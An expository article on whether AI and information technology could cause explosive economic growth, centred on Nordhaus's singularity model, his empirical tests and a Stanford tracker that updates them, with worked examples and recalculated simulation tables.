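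Measured output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year both before 1995 and after 2004. If the measurement error rose from about 1 percentage point in the first period to 2 in the second, true growth rose from about 2.5 to nearly 3.5 percent. That is slightly above the measured rate during the boom of 1995 to 2004, though the boom's true rate would have been higher too. But the corrections by Byrne and colleagues are no larger after 2004 than before 1995, even when they include online shopping and the other extras. Nakamura's larger figure depends on health care, education, new products and consumer surplus, for which the evidence is thinner, and Nakamura himself calls it very incomplete.

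Generative AI may now be adding to the uncounted surplus. In August 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* that generative AI tools gave Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. They found that the average user would want $98 to go without the tools for a month, and multiplied that amount by 82 million users and 12 months. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

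The first estimate equals about 0.3 percent of GDP. Since few people used these tools before late 2022, the surplus added somewhat less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in its first two years, and the later estimate implies a similar pace since then. GDP already includes some of this surplus, because people who use a chatbot at work may name a price that reflects what it helps them earn.

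Such gains could hide an acceleration only if they kept growing faster than the gains from earlier free services did. No official series tracks this. As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which Brynjolfsson's group updates monthly, did not include uncounted productivity growth among its indicators because regular estimates are hard to find. The lab plans to add it using GDP-B. Repeating the same choice experiments every year would show whether the surplus is accelerating, which a single large valuation cannot do.

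## Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity

Cheap computing has not raised economic growth so far, but it might under other conditions. Nordhaus worked out those conditions in a paper he drafted in 2015 and published in 2021. Computer scientists had predicted explosive progress but had used almost no explicit economics. In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus set out to find the economic assumptions behind their prediction and to design tests that others could repeat as new data came in, without arguing for or against the prediction itself.

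### Acceleration without faster invention

Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a boundary that rapid progress in information technology and artificial intelligence might cross, after which growth would rise steeply as improvements spread through the economy. He dates it to the year when annual growth passes 20 percent, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

The idea resembles the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician Irving John Good described in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one. Some growth models have a similar loop, in which ideas help people find more ideas. Suppose the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to A^φ. If φ is above zero, each advance speeds up the next, and *Artificial Intelligence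 and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, shows that A becomes infinite at a definite date. If growth starts at 2 percent a year and φ is 0.5, that date is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years, away. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity almost everywhere they looked, which implies that φ is negative.

In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates because firms use more and more information capital (computers, software and similar assets) in place of labour. This capital improves at the same rate every year, and nobody gets better at inventing. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft cockpit. An airline that goes from two pilots to one doubles its output per pilot, but if its aircraft need no pilot, the supply of pilots no longer limits how much it can fly.

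### Substitution in consumption has a ceiling

People need food as well as information, and factories also need labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheap information therefore depends on how easily information can replace other goods in household spending or other inputs in production.

When the elasticity of substitution between goods in consumption is above 1, it produces "cost euphoria", the reverse of Baumol's growth disease. Growth speeds up but can never exceed the fastest sector's growth rate, because total growth is an average across sectors.

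The shift is also slow when the fast sector starts small. Computers made up about 2 percent of American consumption in 2000, and their relative price then fell by about 10 percent a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share would rise to 2.6 percent in a decade, and Nordhaus says it did almost exactly that. The rise adds only 0.06 percentage points to annual consumption growth. At the same pace, computers would take more than 150 years to reach half of consumption.

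In the 2015 draft Nordhaus called this a demand-side singularity. By the 2017 revision he was using "singularity" only for production, where growth has no such limit. A server that a company installs helps to produce next year's output, which can include more servers, whereas a film that a family streams doesn't help to produce next year's films.

### The production model

The model has two inputs, labour L and information capital K. If A is the productivity of capital and s is the fraction of output that people save and invest, then

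Y = F(AK, L) and dK/dt = sY

Nordhaus also subtracts depreciation, which matters little once growth is fast. A grows at a constant rate h and labour at a constant rate n. All technical progress improves capital, and none of it makes workers more productive. Growth in output is the growth of the two inputs, weighted by the share of income that each one earns:

g = α(h + sY/K) + (1 − α)n

Here α is the capital share, and h + sY/K is the growth rate of effective capital, AK. Effective capital grows both because each machine improves and because people build more machines.

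What happens next depends on α, and α depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. If σ is constant,

α/(1 − α) = constant × (AK/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Effective capital grows faster than labour, so AK/L keeps rising. The capital share rises with it if σ is above 1, stays constant if σ is 1, and falls if σ is below 1.

If σ is below 1, the capital share shrinks toward zero and growth falls toward n, the growth rate of the workforce. So output per person eventually stops growing, no matter how much computers improve. If capital initially earns 40 percent of income and σ is 0.8, output per worker can never exceed 7.7 times its starting level.

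**σ equal to 1.** The capital share is constant, and the economy settles into steady growth with capital and output growing at the same rate. Setting sY/K equal to g in the growth equation gives

g = n + αh/(1 − α)

With α at 0.4, h at 10 percent and a constant workforce, growth is 6.7 percent a year. This case explains why Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and economics, predicted no great acceleration in productivity in 1965, even though he expected computers to become able to do anything a person can do. Nordhaus points out that Simon had assumed a nearly constant capital share. If machines could do everything, that share would rise, and so would growth.

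**σ above 1.** The capital share approaches 100 percent and growth increases without limit.

### The simulation

Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ at 1.25, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and a constant workforce. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200 percent a year, the upper limit of his graph.

The table recalculates this case and adds two other elasticities. All three economies start with capital that earns 40 percent of income and equals three years' output. They save 20 percent of output, and their capital does not wear out. These values are illustrative, but they roughly reproduce the timing in Nordhaus's graph. Growth rates are in percent a year with continuous compounding.

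| Year | Growth, σ = 0.8 | Capital share, σ = 0.8 | Growth, σ = 1 | Growth, σ = 1.25 | Capital share, σ = 1.25 | Wage growth, σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 40% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 40% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 23% | 6.7 | 10.5 | 57% | 8.4 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 13% | 6.7 | 19 | 76% | 15 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 7% | 6.7 | 47 | 93% | 37 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 4% | 6.7 | 214 | 99.9% | 172 |

The three economies have the same technology, saving rate and initial growth rate. In the third, growth passes 20 percent shortly after year 40, when the capital share is just under 80 percent.

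Growth explodes because capital helps to produce more capital. Once capital earns nearly all income, labour hardly matters, and output is simply proportional to effective capital. The growth equation becomes

g = h + sY/K, with Y/K rising at the rate h

Suppose a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and people save a fifth of that output. The capital stock then grows by 10 percent a year. If the productivity of capital also rises by 10 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent. After seven years, a dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year, and growth reaches 30 percent. It reaches 50 percent after 14 years and 90 percent after 21. Growth is finite at every date, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a definite date, as it does when existing ideas speed up the discovery of new ones enough.

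### Soaring wages and a vanishing labour share

Wages in the simulation grow by 200 percent a year by year 80, although labour's share of income is close to zero. With σ at 1.25, machines are good substitutes for workers but not perfect ones, so a worker still adds something that more machines cannot quite replace. As capital becomes abundant, that contribution becomes more valuable. With a constant workforce and no technical progress that favours labour, the model implies

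wage growth = output growth / σ

Wages therefore grow 80 percent as fast as output when σ is 1.25. By the time output has risen 32-fold, wages have risen 16-fold and labour's share of income has halved. Nordhaus compares workers' income to the crumbs of an increasingly enormous cake.

This benefit to workers depends on σ staying moderate. If σ were 5, wages would grow only a fifth as fast as output, and with perfect substitutes they would not grow at all. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) add that wages can fall if robots become efficient enough to produce goods without people, because investors may then move capital out of the equipment that workers use and into robots.

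Averages can also hide large differences between workers. Nordhaus considers an economy in which machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers but not for skilled ones. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of capital, while skilled wages rise sharply. In the nineteenth century, people who could add long columns of figures quickly earned a premium, which mechanical calculators eliminated. Nordhaus adds that the pattern could reverse if computers replaced doctors and teachers before manual workers.

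In Nordhaus's model, the return on capital rises as growth accelerates, because it equals αY/K and both α and Y/K are rising. In the recalculated example, the return climbs from 13 percent a year to nearly 190 percent by year 60. Trammell and Korinek also find that interest rates rise in this situation. Nordhaus's remark that the return on capital and real interest rates fall to zero therefore does not fit the model.

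### How much depends on the assumptions

Nordhaus counts every input except information capital as "labour", including buildings, trucks and ordinary machines. A richer economy can produce more of these, so treating them as fixed makes the model understate growth.

The starting share of capital has the opposite effect. In the example above it is 40 percent, which is close to the share of all capital in American business. Computers and software earn only about 10 percent of business income. If effective capital grows by 15 percent a year and σ is 1.25, capital takes about 14 years to reach 50 percent of income from 40 percent, but about 73 years from 10 percent. Computing has improved much faster than the simulation's 10 percent a year, which would shorten these times. But with σ at 1.25, such rapid improvement should also have raised computers' share of income, which has fallen since 2000.

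The model assumes that technical progress is free and never slows down, but chip makers needed an 18-fold increase in research effort to keep progress steady. An economy growing explosively could fund far more research, so it is unclear whether treating progress as free makes the model too optimistic. Even if capital stopped improving in year 60 of the example, growth would settle at about 28 percent a year, because existing machines would keep producing more machines.

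Land, energy and raw materials do not limit growth in the model. Nordhaus defends this assumption by pointing to how much less energy computers now need. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed about 55 watts for each calculation per second. A desktop computer now needs 75 watts for 10 trillion calculations per second, so the energy per calculation has fallen by a factor of nearly 10 trillion. He concludes that miniaturisation could overcome physical limits.

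That is a weak argument for the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues note that the efficiency of power plants has improved only modestly and that the laws of thermodynamics leave little room for more. Trammell and Korinek report that humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface, which leaves plenty of room at today's growth rates. But in the recalculated simulation, output passes 5,000 times its starting level around year 55. If energy use began near today's level and grew in proportion to output, it would by then nearly equal all of that solar energy. Growth would already have been above 20 percent for more than a decade, so this limit would not prevent a singularity by Nordhaus's definition, but it makes the later part of his graph hard to believe.

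A milder constraint would turn ever-rising growth into fast, steady growth. Suppose land and other natural resources always earn 5 percent of income and capital eventually earns the other 95 percent. The equation for σ equal to 1 then applies with α at 0.95, and growth levels off at 19 times h, or 190 percent a year if capital improves by 10 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek use a formula in which technical progress raises the productivity of all inputs together. With progress of 1.2 percent a year, about the American average since 1950, it gives growth of 24 percent a year. If the economy could not replace natural resources so easily, with an elasticity below 1, the limited supply of them would eventually stop growth.

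### Hanson's criticism

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the first draft in a 2015 blog post titled *Failed Singularity Model*. He noted that growth in the model accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. He also objected that the model fits the evidence badly. Four of its six predictions had the wrong sign in Nordhaus's own data, and the best estimates of the elasticity of substitution were below 1. Hanson thought the paper set a good standard for future work, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fitted the data better.

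The same improvement adds more to growth as capital's share of income rises, so it is not a flaw that growth in the model accelerates while innovation stays constant. The poor fit is also less damaging than it sounds, because the model predicts acceleration only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the model predicts that better computers will eventually stop mattering for growth. The data are evidence against the claim that the American economy is already on the accelerating path, which Nordhaus also rejected.

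Hanson's objection is stronger against the assumption of a fixed elasticity. A model that takes σ as given cannot explain how it would rise in an economy where it is below 1 today. Trammell and Korinek describe one way this could happen, in a model that Hanson's earlier work partly inspired. Suppose a robot could do everything a worker does, but costs $200,000 a year, while workers earn $60,000. Firms don't buy the robot, so it doesn't affect the results of a study of how they substitute between capital and labour. If wages grow by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost stays the same, firms start buying robots after about 61 years. From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin.

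*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a singularity that does not require a high elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the model, every task that people or machines perform generates data, which developers use to train AI systems. More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and makes it profitable to automate others. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks can be complements even though machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task. As machines take over more tasks, the substitution within tasks comes to dominate in the economy as a whole. When people can also invest in more capital, growth explodes within a finite time.

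This meets Hanson's request for a concrete model that does not require capital and labour to be good substitutes today. The result is theoretical, however, and does not show that the real economy accumulates useful data fast enough. It also reverses Nordhaus's prediction for workers, with wages rising at first and then stagnating because the data from their work eventually trains the machines that replace them.

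## Nordhaus's tests and what they show today

In Nordhaus's model, growth explodes only if information can easily replace other inputs in production. He looked for signs of this in American data, first in household spending and then in production, and concluded that the singularity "is not near". Researchers at Stanford now repeat part of his analysis every month.

The results below come from Nordhaus's January 2017 revision. Its six production tests match the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's list for the article published in 2021. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two different tests, on wages and the price of capital, which probably come from another draft. The blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces the published article's introduction. There, Nordhaus calls his conclusion tentative but says the tests can give early warning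 of a singularity.

### Do people spend more on what gets cheaper?

The Bureau of Economic Analysis has records of American consumer spending and prices since 1929, divided into 89 categories that range from owner-occupied housing to food eaten on the farm. Nordhaus used them to estimate

change in log spending share = constant + b × change in log relative price

If b is positive, goods that get cheaper lose share, and growth slows as Baumol predicted. If b is negative, they gain share and growth speeds up. In an economy with two goods, b is roughly 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The table adds the elasticity that each estimate would imply. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the estimate.

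| Period | b | t-statistic | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | −1.6 | 1.17 |
| 1929–2012 as one period | 0.44 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| All four subperiods pooled | 0.19 | 2.1 | 0.81 |

The pooled estimate implies that a product whose relative price falls by 10 percent a year loses about 2 percent of its share each year, so a 5 percent share would fall to 4.9 percent after one year. Nordhaus estimates that this slows annual consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points, because the shares of fast and slow industries had hardly changed over the previous two decades.

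The evidence is weaker for the computer age than for the whole period. Most of the effect comes from 1948 to 1969. After 1990 the sign reverses, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The regression for 1929–2012 also covers only 48 categories, and it can hardly include products that did not exist in 1929.

Nordhaus looked separately at six groups of information products and found that three gained share of spending between 1990 and 2012 while the other three lost share. The relative price of information equipment, which includes home computers, fell by 21 percent a year while its share rose by nearly 5 percent a year. This implies an elasticity of about 1.2. Video equipment also became much cheaper, but its share fell. The share of internet access grew by 25 percent a year, mostly because households were going online for the first time, while its price fell by only 5 percent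 a year.

The regression assumes that technology causes price changes. If rising demand for medical care pushes up its price, spending and price rise together, and b comes out too high. Nordhaus also points out that a single product could come to dominate consumption. An average across 89 categories would not show this until the product was already large.

### Six tests of production

Growth in the simulation passes 20 percent a year when capital earns about 80 percent of income. Nordhaus therefore extended the trends that pointed toward a singularity to see when they would reach 80 percent.

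| Prediction | American data | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Nonfarm business, 1948–2014 | 1.08 without a time trend, 0.66 with one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP, 1890–2014 | Peak in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Fails |
| Capital's share of income rises | 1948–2015 | Up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Passes; 80% around 2100 |
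| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Ratio fell in every period | Fails |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Up, but slowly | Passes; 80% in more than 100 years |
| Productivity speeds up in industries that use information technology, because statistics miss its improvement | Detailed industries, 1987–2014 | No general acceleration | Fails |

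The wage test from the forum discussion would also fail. In the model, wages grow faster and faster along with output. Nordhaus's appendix shows that real wages in private business grew 2.3 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, 2.6 percent in the 1990s and 1.5 percent from 2000 to 2013.

Productivity growth is the most direct test of acceleration, but Nordhaus notes that it could rise for reasons unrelated to computers. Faster productivity growth would therefore be weak evidence for his mechanism, though its absence is stronger evidence that no acceleration had begun.

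### Two estimates of one elasticity

To estimate the elasticity, Nordhaus compared capital's share of income with the amount of capital per hour of work:

log(capital's share / labour's share) = constant + ((σ − 1)/σ) × log(capital / labour) + trend × time

Suppose capital per hour doubles and the ratio of capital income to labour income rises by 5 percent. Without a time trend, the equation attributes the whole rise to substitution and gives a σ of 1.08. But if σ were 0.66, doubling capital per hour would on its own have cut the ratio by 30 percent. Technical progress that favoured capital must then have raised the ratio by about 50 percent to produce the 5 percent rise. The time trend allows for this bias in technical progress when it is steady.

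The version with a trend fits Nordhaus's theory better, because his model assumes that all technical progress improves capital. It gives an elasticity below 1 in every period he examined. But these estimates could be too low, because the trend absorbs the steady long-run movements and leaves only shorter fluctuations, in which firms have little time to reorganise. After Nordhaus corrected for deviations that persist from one year to the next, neither version's estimate differed clearly from 1.

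The estimated elasticity rises from 0.93 before 1965 to 1.19 after it without a trend, and from 0.48 to 0.83 with one. The increase matters because an economy with an elasticity below 1 could gradually move above it. Most other studies of capital and labour put the elasticity below 1.

The singularity depends specifically on information capital, so Nordhaus also calculated an elasticity for each type of asset from changes in its price and its share of the capital stock. For information-processing equipment, the elasticity was 1.57 over 1929–2015 but 0.71 after 2000. For computers, it fell from 1.33 in 1965–1989 to 1.05 in the 1990s and 0.60 after 2000. Software stayed above 1, at 1.25 in the latest period. These elasticities are simple ratios of trends, so the method assumes that price changes caused every change in an asset's share. If companies bought software because they had found new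 uses for it, the calculation would overstate how readily they substitute toward it.

### Why capital's share is rising

Nordhaus measured capital's share as all income except labour compensation. If that share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the years used to estimate the trend. He calls this kind of projection primitive.

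More recent figures leave the date almost unchanged. In *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that labour compensation fell to 52.9 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.1 percent for everything else. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, the remaining 33 points would take 70 years.

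Capital's share of income can rise without machines replacing workers. Capital income in these data includes rents, profits, depreciation, mineral royalties and some of what self-employed people earn from their own work. Nordhaus treats his figures as an upper limit on the true rise because some economists attribute much of the recorded increase to housing or measurement error.

Housing cannot be the whole explanation, because capital's share also rose in nonfarm business, which excludes the rent that the accounts credit to people who live in their own homes. Market power is harder to rule out. Suppose a firm pays $60 in wages and $30 for its capital, and sells its output for $90. If it loses its competitors and raises its prices by 10 percent, it receives $99 for the same output. Labour's share falls from 67 to 61 percent, although the firm's machines and workers have not changed.

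Slow growth alongside a rising capital share also counts against a singularity, because in the model growth and capital's share accelerate together. In the United States, capital's share rose quickly after 2000, but productivity growth fell after 2004. Higher profit margins would produce that pattern. The process that Jones and Tonetti describe, in which firms keep giving machines new tasks while capital and labour remain poor substitutes, would also produce it.

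### A capital-output test that points the wrong way

Nordhaus expected effective capital, which counts machines by what they can do, to rise ever faster relative to output. But the ratio of private capital to business output fell by 0.5 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2 percent a year in the 1990s and 0.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2012. The capital figures include official adjustments for quality. Information-processing equipment rose relative to output by 6.4, 5.5 and 3.9 percent a year in the same periods, but it was too small a part of the capital stock to raise the overall ratio.

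This test is a poor way to distinguish a singularity from stagnation. If A is the productivity of capital, K its quantity, Y output and α capital's share of income, the model implies

AK/Y = constant × α^(σ/(σ−1))

In the simulated economy with σ at 1.25, the exponent is 5. Capital's share rises from 40 to 93 percent in 60 years, so effective capital rises about 70-fold relative to output. With σ at 0.8, the exponent is −4. Capital's share falls from 40 to 7 percent, so effective capital rises about a thousandfold relative to output. The rise is larger in the economy where growth dies out because the additional computing power adds so little to that economy's output.

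The ratio also rises ever more slowly in the exploding economy, levelling off as capital's share approaches 100 percent. A slowing rise like the one in information-processing equipment is therefore not evidence against a singularity. The fall in the overall ratio shows only that other kinds of capital still dominate the total.

### What counts as information capital

Nordhaus's fifth test passes because he defines information capital broadly. The table shows each asset as a percentage of American private fixed assets at current prices.

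| Asset | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Research and development | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Software | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Other intellectual property, such as films | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Total | 4.6 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

The total would reach 80 percent around 2150 if it kept growing at its average percentage rate for 1960–2012, but would take more than 400 years to get there at its rate since 1990.

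Nearly all of the increase since 1990 came from research and development, a category that covers new drugs and car engines as well as computing. Equipment and software together went from 5.2 to 5.3 percent of the capital stock. Computers alone fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent, much as their share of business income fell after 2000. The test therefore appears to conflict with the income figures only because it counts research as information capital.

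Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows that information-processing equipment fell as a share of all business equipment from 2000 to 2015, then returned to its level of the early 2000s. Part of any further increase may reflect higher prices, because these figures value equipment at what it would cost today. If memory prices double, the share rises even if companies install no more memory.

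### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a public set of indicators of AI's economic effects in June 2026. One part, the Transformation Tracker, updates Nordhaus's tests. It tracks progress toward an economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster, such as growth that no longer depends on the supply of workers.

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests, on productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and it dropped unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes it regularly. It also dropped the capital-output ratio because it could move either way. The ratio might rise at first if companies built a great deal of capital before it raised output much, but it would eventually fall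 as each unit of capital produced more and more.

The lab also added new indicators. Real interest rates should rise if investors expect rapid growth, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Energy use should rise because machines need power.

Another addition measures how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain. Suppose a chip factory sells $100 of chips. It pays $30 in wages and $20 to a supplier, and the remaining $50 goes to the owners of its capital. If the supplier pays $10 to its workers and the other $10 goes to the owners of its capital, capital receives $60 in total, or 60 percent of the price. At 100 percent, machines would be making more machines without paid human work at any stage, which is close to the process that drives the explosion in Nordhaus's model. Higher profit margins could raise the figure, but they could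 not easily bring it to 100 percent while the industry still needed workers.

### How the tracker assigns grades

The lab grades each indicator by comparing recent values with what ordinary variation would produce:

1. It converts shares to log odds, log(s/(1 − s)), because a share cannot exceed 100 percent while a growth rate can.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows each deviation from the trend to persist for a while.
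3. It simulates many possible paths after 2019. They vary around the trend's 2010 value, which stays constant instead of continuing to rise or fall.
4. It compares the indicator's average over the latest year with the simulated averages.

An indicator counts as mild evidence if it reaches the 80th percentile of the simulations, strong evidence if it reaches the 95th, and contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th. Otherwise it is neutral. The table gives the results of 1 July 2026.

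| Indicator | Grade | Recent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Real ten-year interest rate | Mild | High, but not clearly abnormal |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
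| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising again since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
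| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Overall, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds "no decisive evidence" of transformation. In May, it graded two indicators strong, three mild and seven neutral. The change since the first version, then called the Takeoff Tracker, came from real interest rates, which the lab had graded neutral.

If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the twelve indicators would still have a one-in-five chance of a mild or strong grade, so two or three would receive one on average. Six did, but the indicators are not independent, because three of those six measure overlapping parts of the capital stock.

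The constant baseline also explains much of the result. A share that has risen by 0.4 points a year since 2010 is now more than 6 points above the baseline, even if the rise never sped up. Both strong grades are for trends of this kind, which began long before generative AI. The lab chose the baseline so that a continuing trend would count as evidence and an indicator that had been falling would have to recover before it counted. This is consistent with Nordhaus's model, in which capital's share rises for decades before growth explodes, but it means that a strong grade does not show that AI changed anything.

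The growth indicators have a different problem, because only a large change would move them out of the neutral category. The standard deviation of quarterly productivity growth has recently been 1.9 points. If quarters are independent, the standard deviation of a four-quarter average is about 0.95 points. Measured against the 2007–2019 average of 1.5 percent, labour productivity would then have to grow by about 2.3 percent in a year for a mild grade and 3.1 percent for a strong one. The lab's thresholds will differ because it uses a longer record.

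By that rough standard, productivity was still in the neutral range in the autumn. It grew by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in that quarter. One quarter of data is too little to judge a trend, but manufacturing productivity would have to grow much faster before machines could make more machines without human work.

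### Would the tests give any warning?

National statistics measure what companies have already produced, earned and built. If machines can replace workers only once they are capable or cheap enough, these figures may barely change until shortly before growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek's $200,000 robot, for example, would not affect the capital share or the measured elasticity until companies began to buy it.

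The warning period is much longer in Nordhaus's own model. In the recalculated simulation, capital's share rises from 40 to 57 percent over the first 20 years, or about 0.85 percentage points a year, while growth is still well below the 20 percent threshold. That is nearly twice the recent American pace and would be easy to see within a decade. His tests are therefore good at detecting the gradual singularity he modelled, but they are much weaker evidence against a sudden one.

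Investment and interest rates can give earlier signs, because they depend on what people expect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find a sharp rise in data centre investment but only small effects on aggregate productivity so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, though they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects. Heavy investment shows that companies expect high returns, but this is weaker evidence than the returns themselves because companies can be wrong, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s. Real interest rates are ambiguous because heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

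Nordhaus's method of estimating dates also has a problem, because he extended past trends to test a model that predicts acceleration. How much this matters depends on where a share starts. Suppose information capital earns 10 percent of income, σ is 1.25, and effective capital grows 15 percent a year faster than labour. Its share initially rises by 0.27 points a year. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 80 percent after about 260 years. In the model it does so after about 120, because the share rises faster as it approaches one half.

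The error is small for capital as a whole, because its share is already close to one half. A curve of the same shape, fitted to the recent pace, reaches 80 percent in about 80 years, compared with 70 years for the straight line. A change of pace would make far more difference. If capital's share rose as fast as in the simulation, it would reach 80 percent in less than 40 years. Nordhaus's "around 2100" is best read as the projected date if there is no acceleration, so it isn't evidence that acceleration won't happen.

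Participants in the forum discussion compared the tests with the work of David Roodman, who fitted a growth model to world output over thousands of years and found a pattern of acceleration. Roodman's model relies on fewer assumptions about how growth happens, but it explains less about what would cause an explosion in growth. One participant objected that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data, but also estimated that the recent stagnation should delay Roodman's projected acceleration by at least 20 to 40 years, since slow growth tends to persist. The same participant suggested that past acceleration may have come from population growth, which is unlikely to continue in the same way. In that case, the long record supports a singularity only if machines can do what additional people once did.

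## Whether automating most work would end steady growth

For most of history, larger populations came up with more ideas, and the resulting technology fed still more people. Davidson (2021) uses this loop to explain why world output grew faster and faster over 10,000 years in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The loop broke down around 1900, as families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Today, an economy that doubles its output can double its machines, but it does not get twice as many workers.

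Some economists argue that AI could restore the loop. Every technology so far has taken over some tasks and left the rest to people, so labour has stayed scarce. If AI and robots could do nearly all tasks, companies could manufacture more of them instead of hiring people, and output would grow with the stock of machines. If AI also did the research, the machines would improve as their number grew. Davidson calls growth of more than 30 percent a year explosive. At 30 percent, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with more than twenty at its present pace.

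### When companies can build workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask what happens when an economy doubles every input it can produce. If b measures how strongly output responds, doubling these inputs multiplies output by 2^b. Doubling research spending as well eventually improves technology by about 25 percent, or 2^0.32, according to estimates from Bloom and colleagues. Together, the two multiply output by

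2^b × 2^0.32 = 2^(b + 0.32)

Growth accelerates if doubling capital and research more than doubles output, which requires b to be above 0.68. Today an economy can produce capital but not workers, and capital has earned about 35 percent of income in American business. With b at 0.35, doubling capital and research raises output by only 59 percent, which is too little to double them again. If machines can also replace workers, b is close to 1 and output rises 2.5-fold. Each doubling then produces more than enough output for the next, so growth speeds up even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

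Growth could become explosive even without better technology, simply because companies keep adding machine workers. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that labour accounts for 70 percent of production and capital for the rest. If people save a share s of output, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when

cost of one machine worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is $15,000. In 2023, chips that could do as many calculations as a human brain cost about that much, but estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. If the brain's computing power is ten times higher, the chips cost $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. Chip prices had been halving about every 2.5 years. At that pace, the gap would close in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the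 brain does.

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models, while automating research alone might not. Robots are therefore important, because an economy with unlimited automated scientists but only human builders, nurses and drivers would still be short of labour.

### Why the last few tasks matter so much

Some tasks may stay hard to automate for decades. Jones and Tonetti suggest as examples calming a patient with dementia during the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. When tasks are complements, a few such tasks can limit growth in the whole economy.

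The table applies the weak-link formula to an economy in which all tasks start with equal costs and machines become infinitely productive at the ones they take over. The results are multiples of the original output. Under full reallocation, the people and equipment that automation frees do the remaining tasks equally well.

| Tasks left to people | No reallocation, σ = 0.3 | Full reallocation, σ = 0.3 | Full reallocation, σ = 0.5 |
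|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 10 | 25 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 | 400 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 0% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

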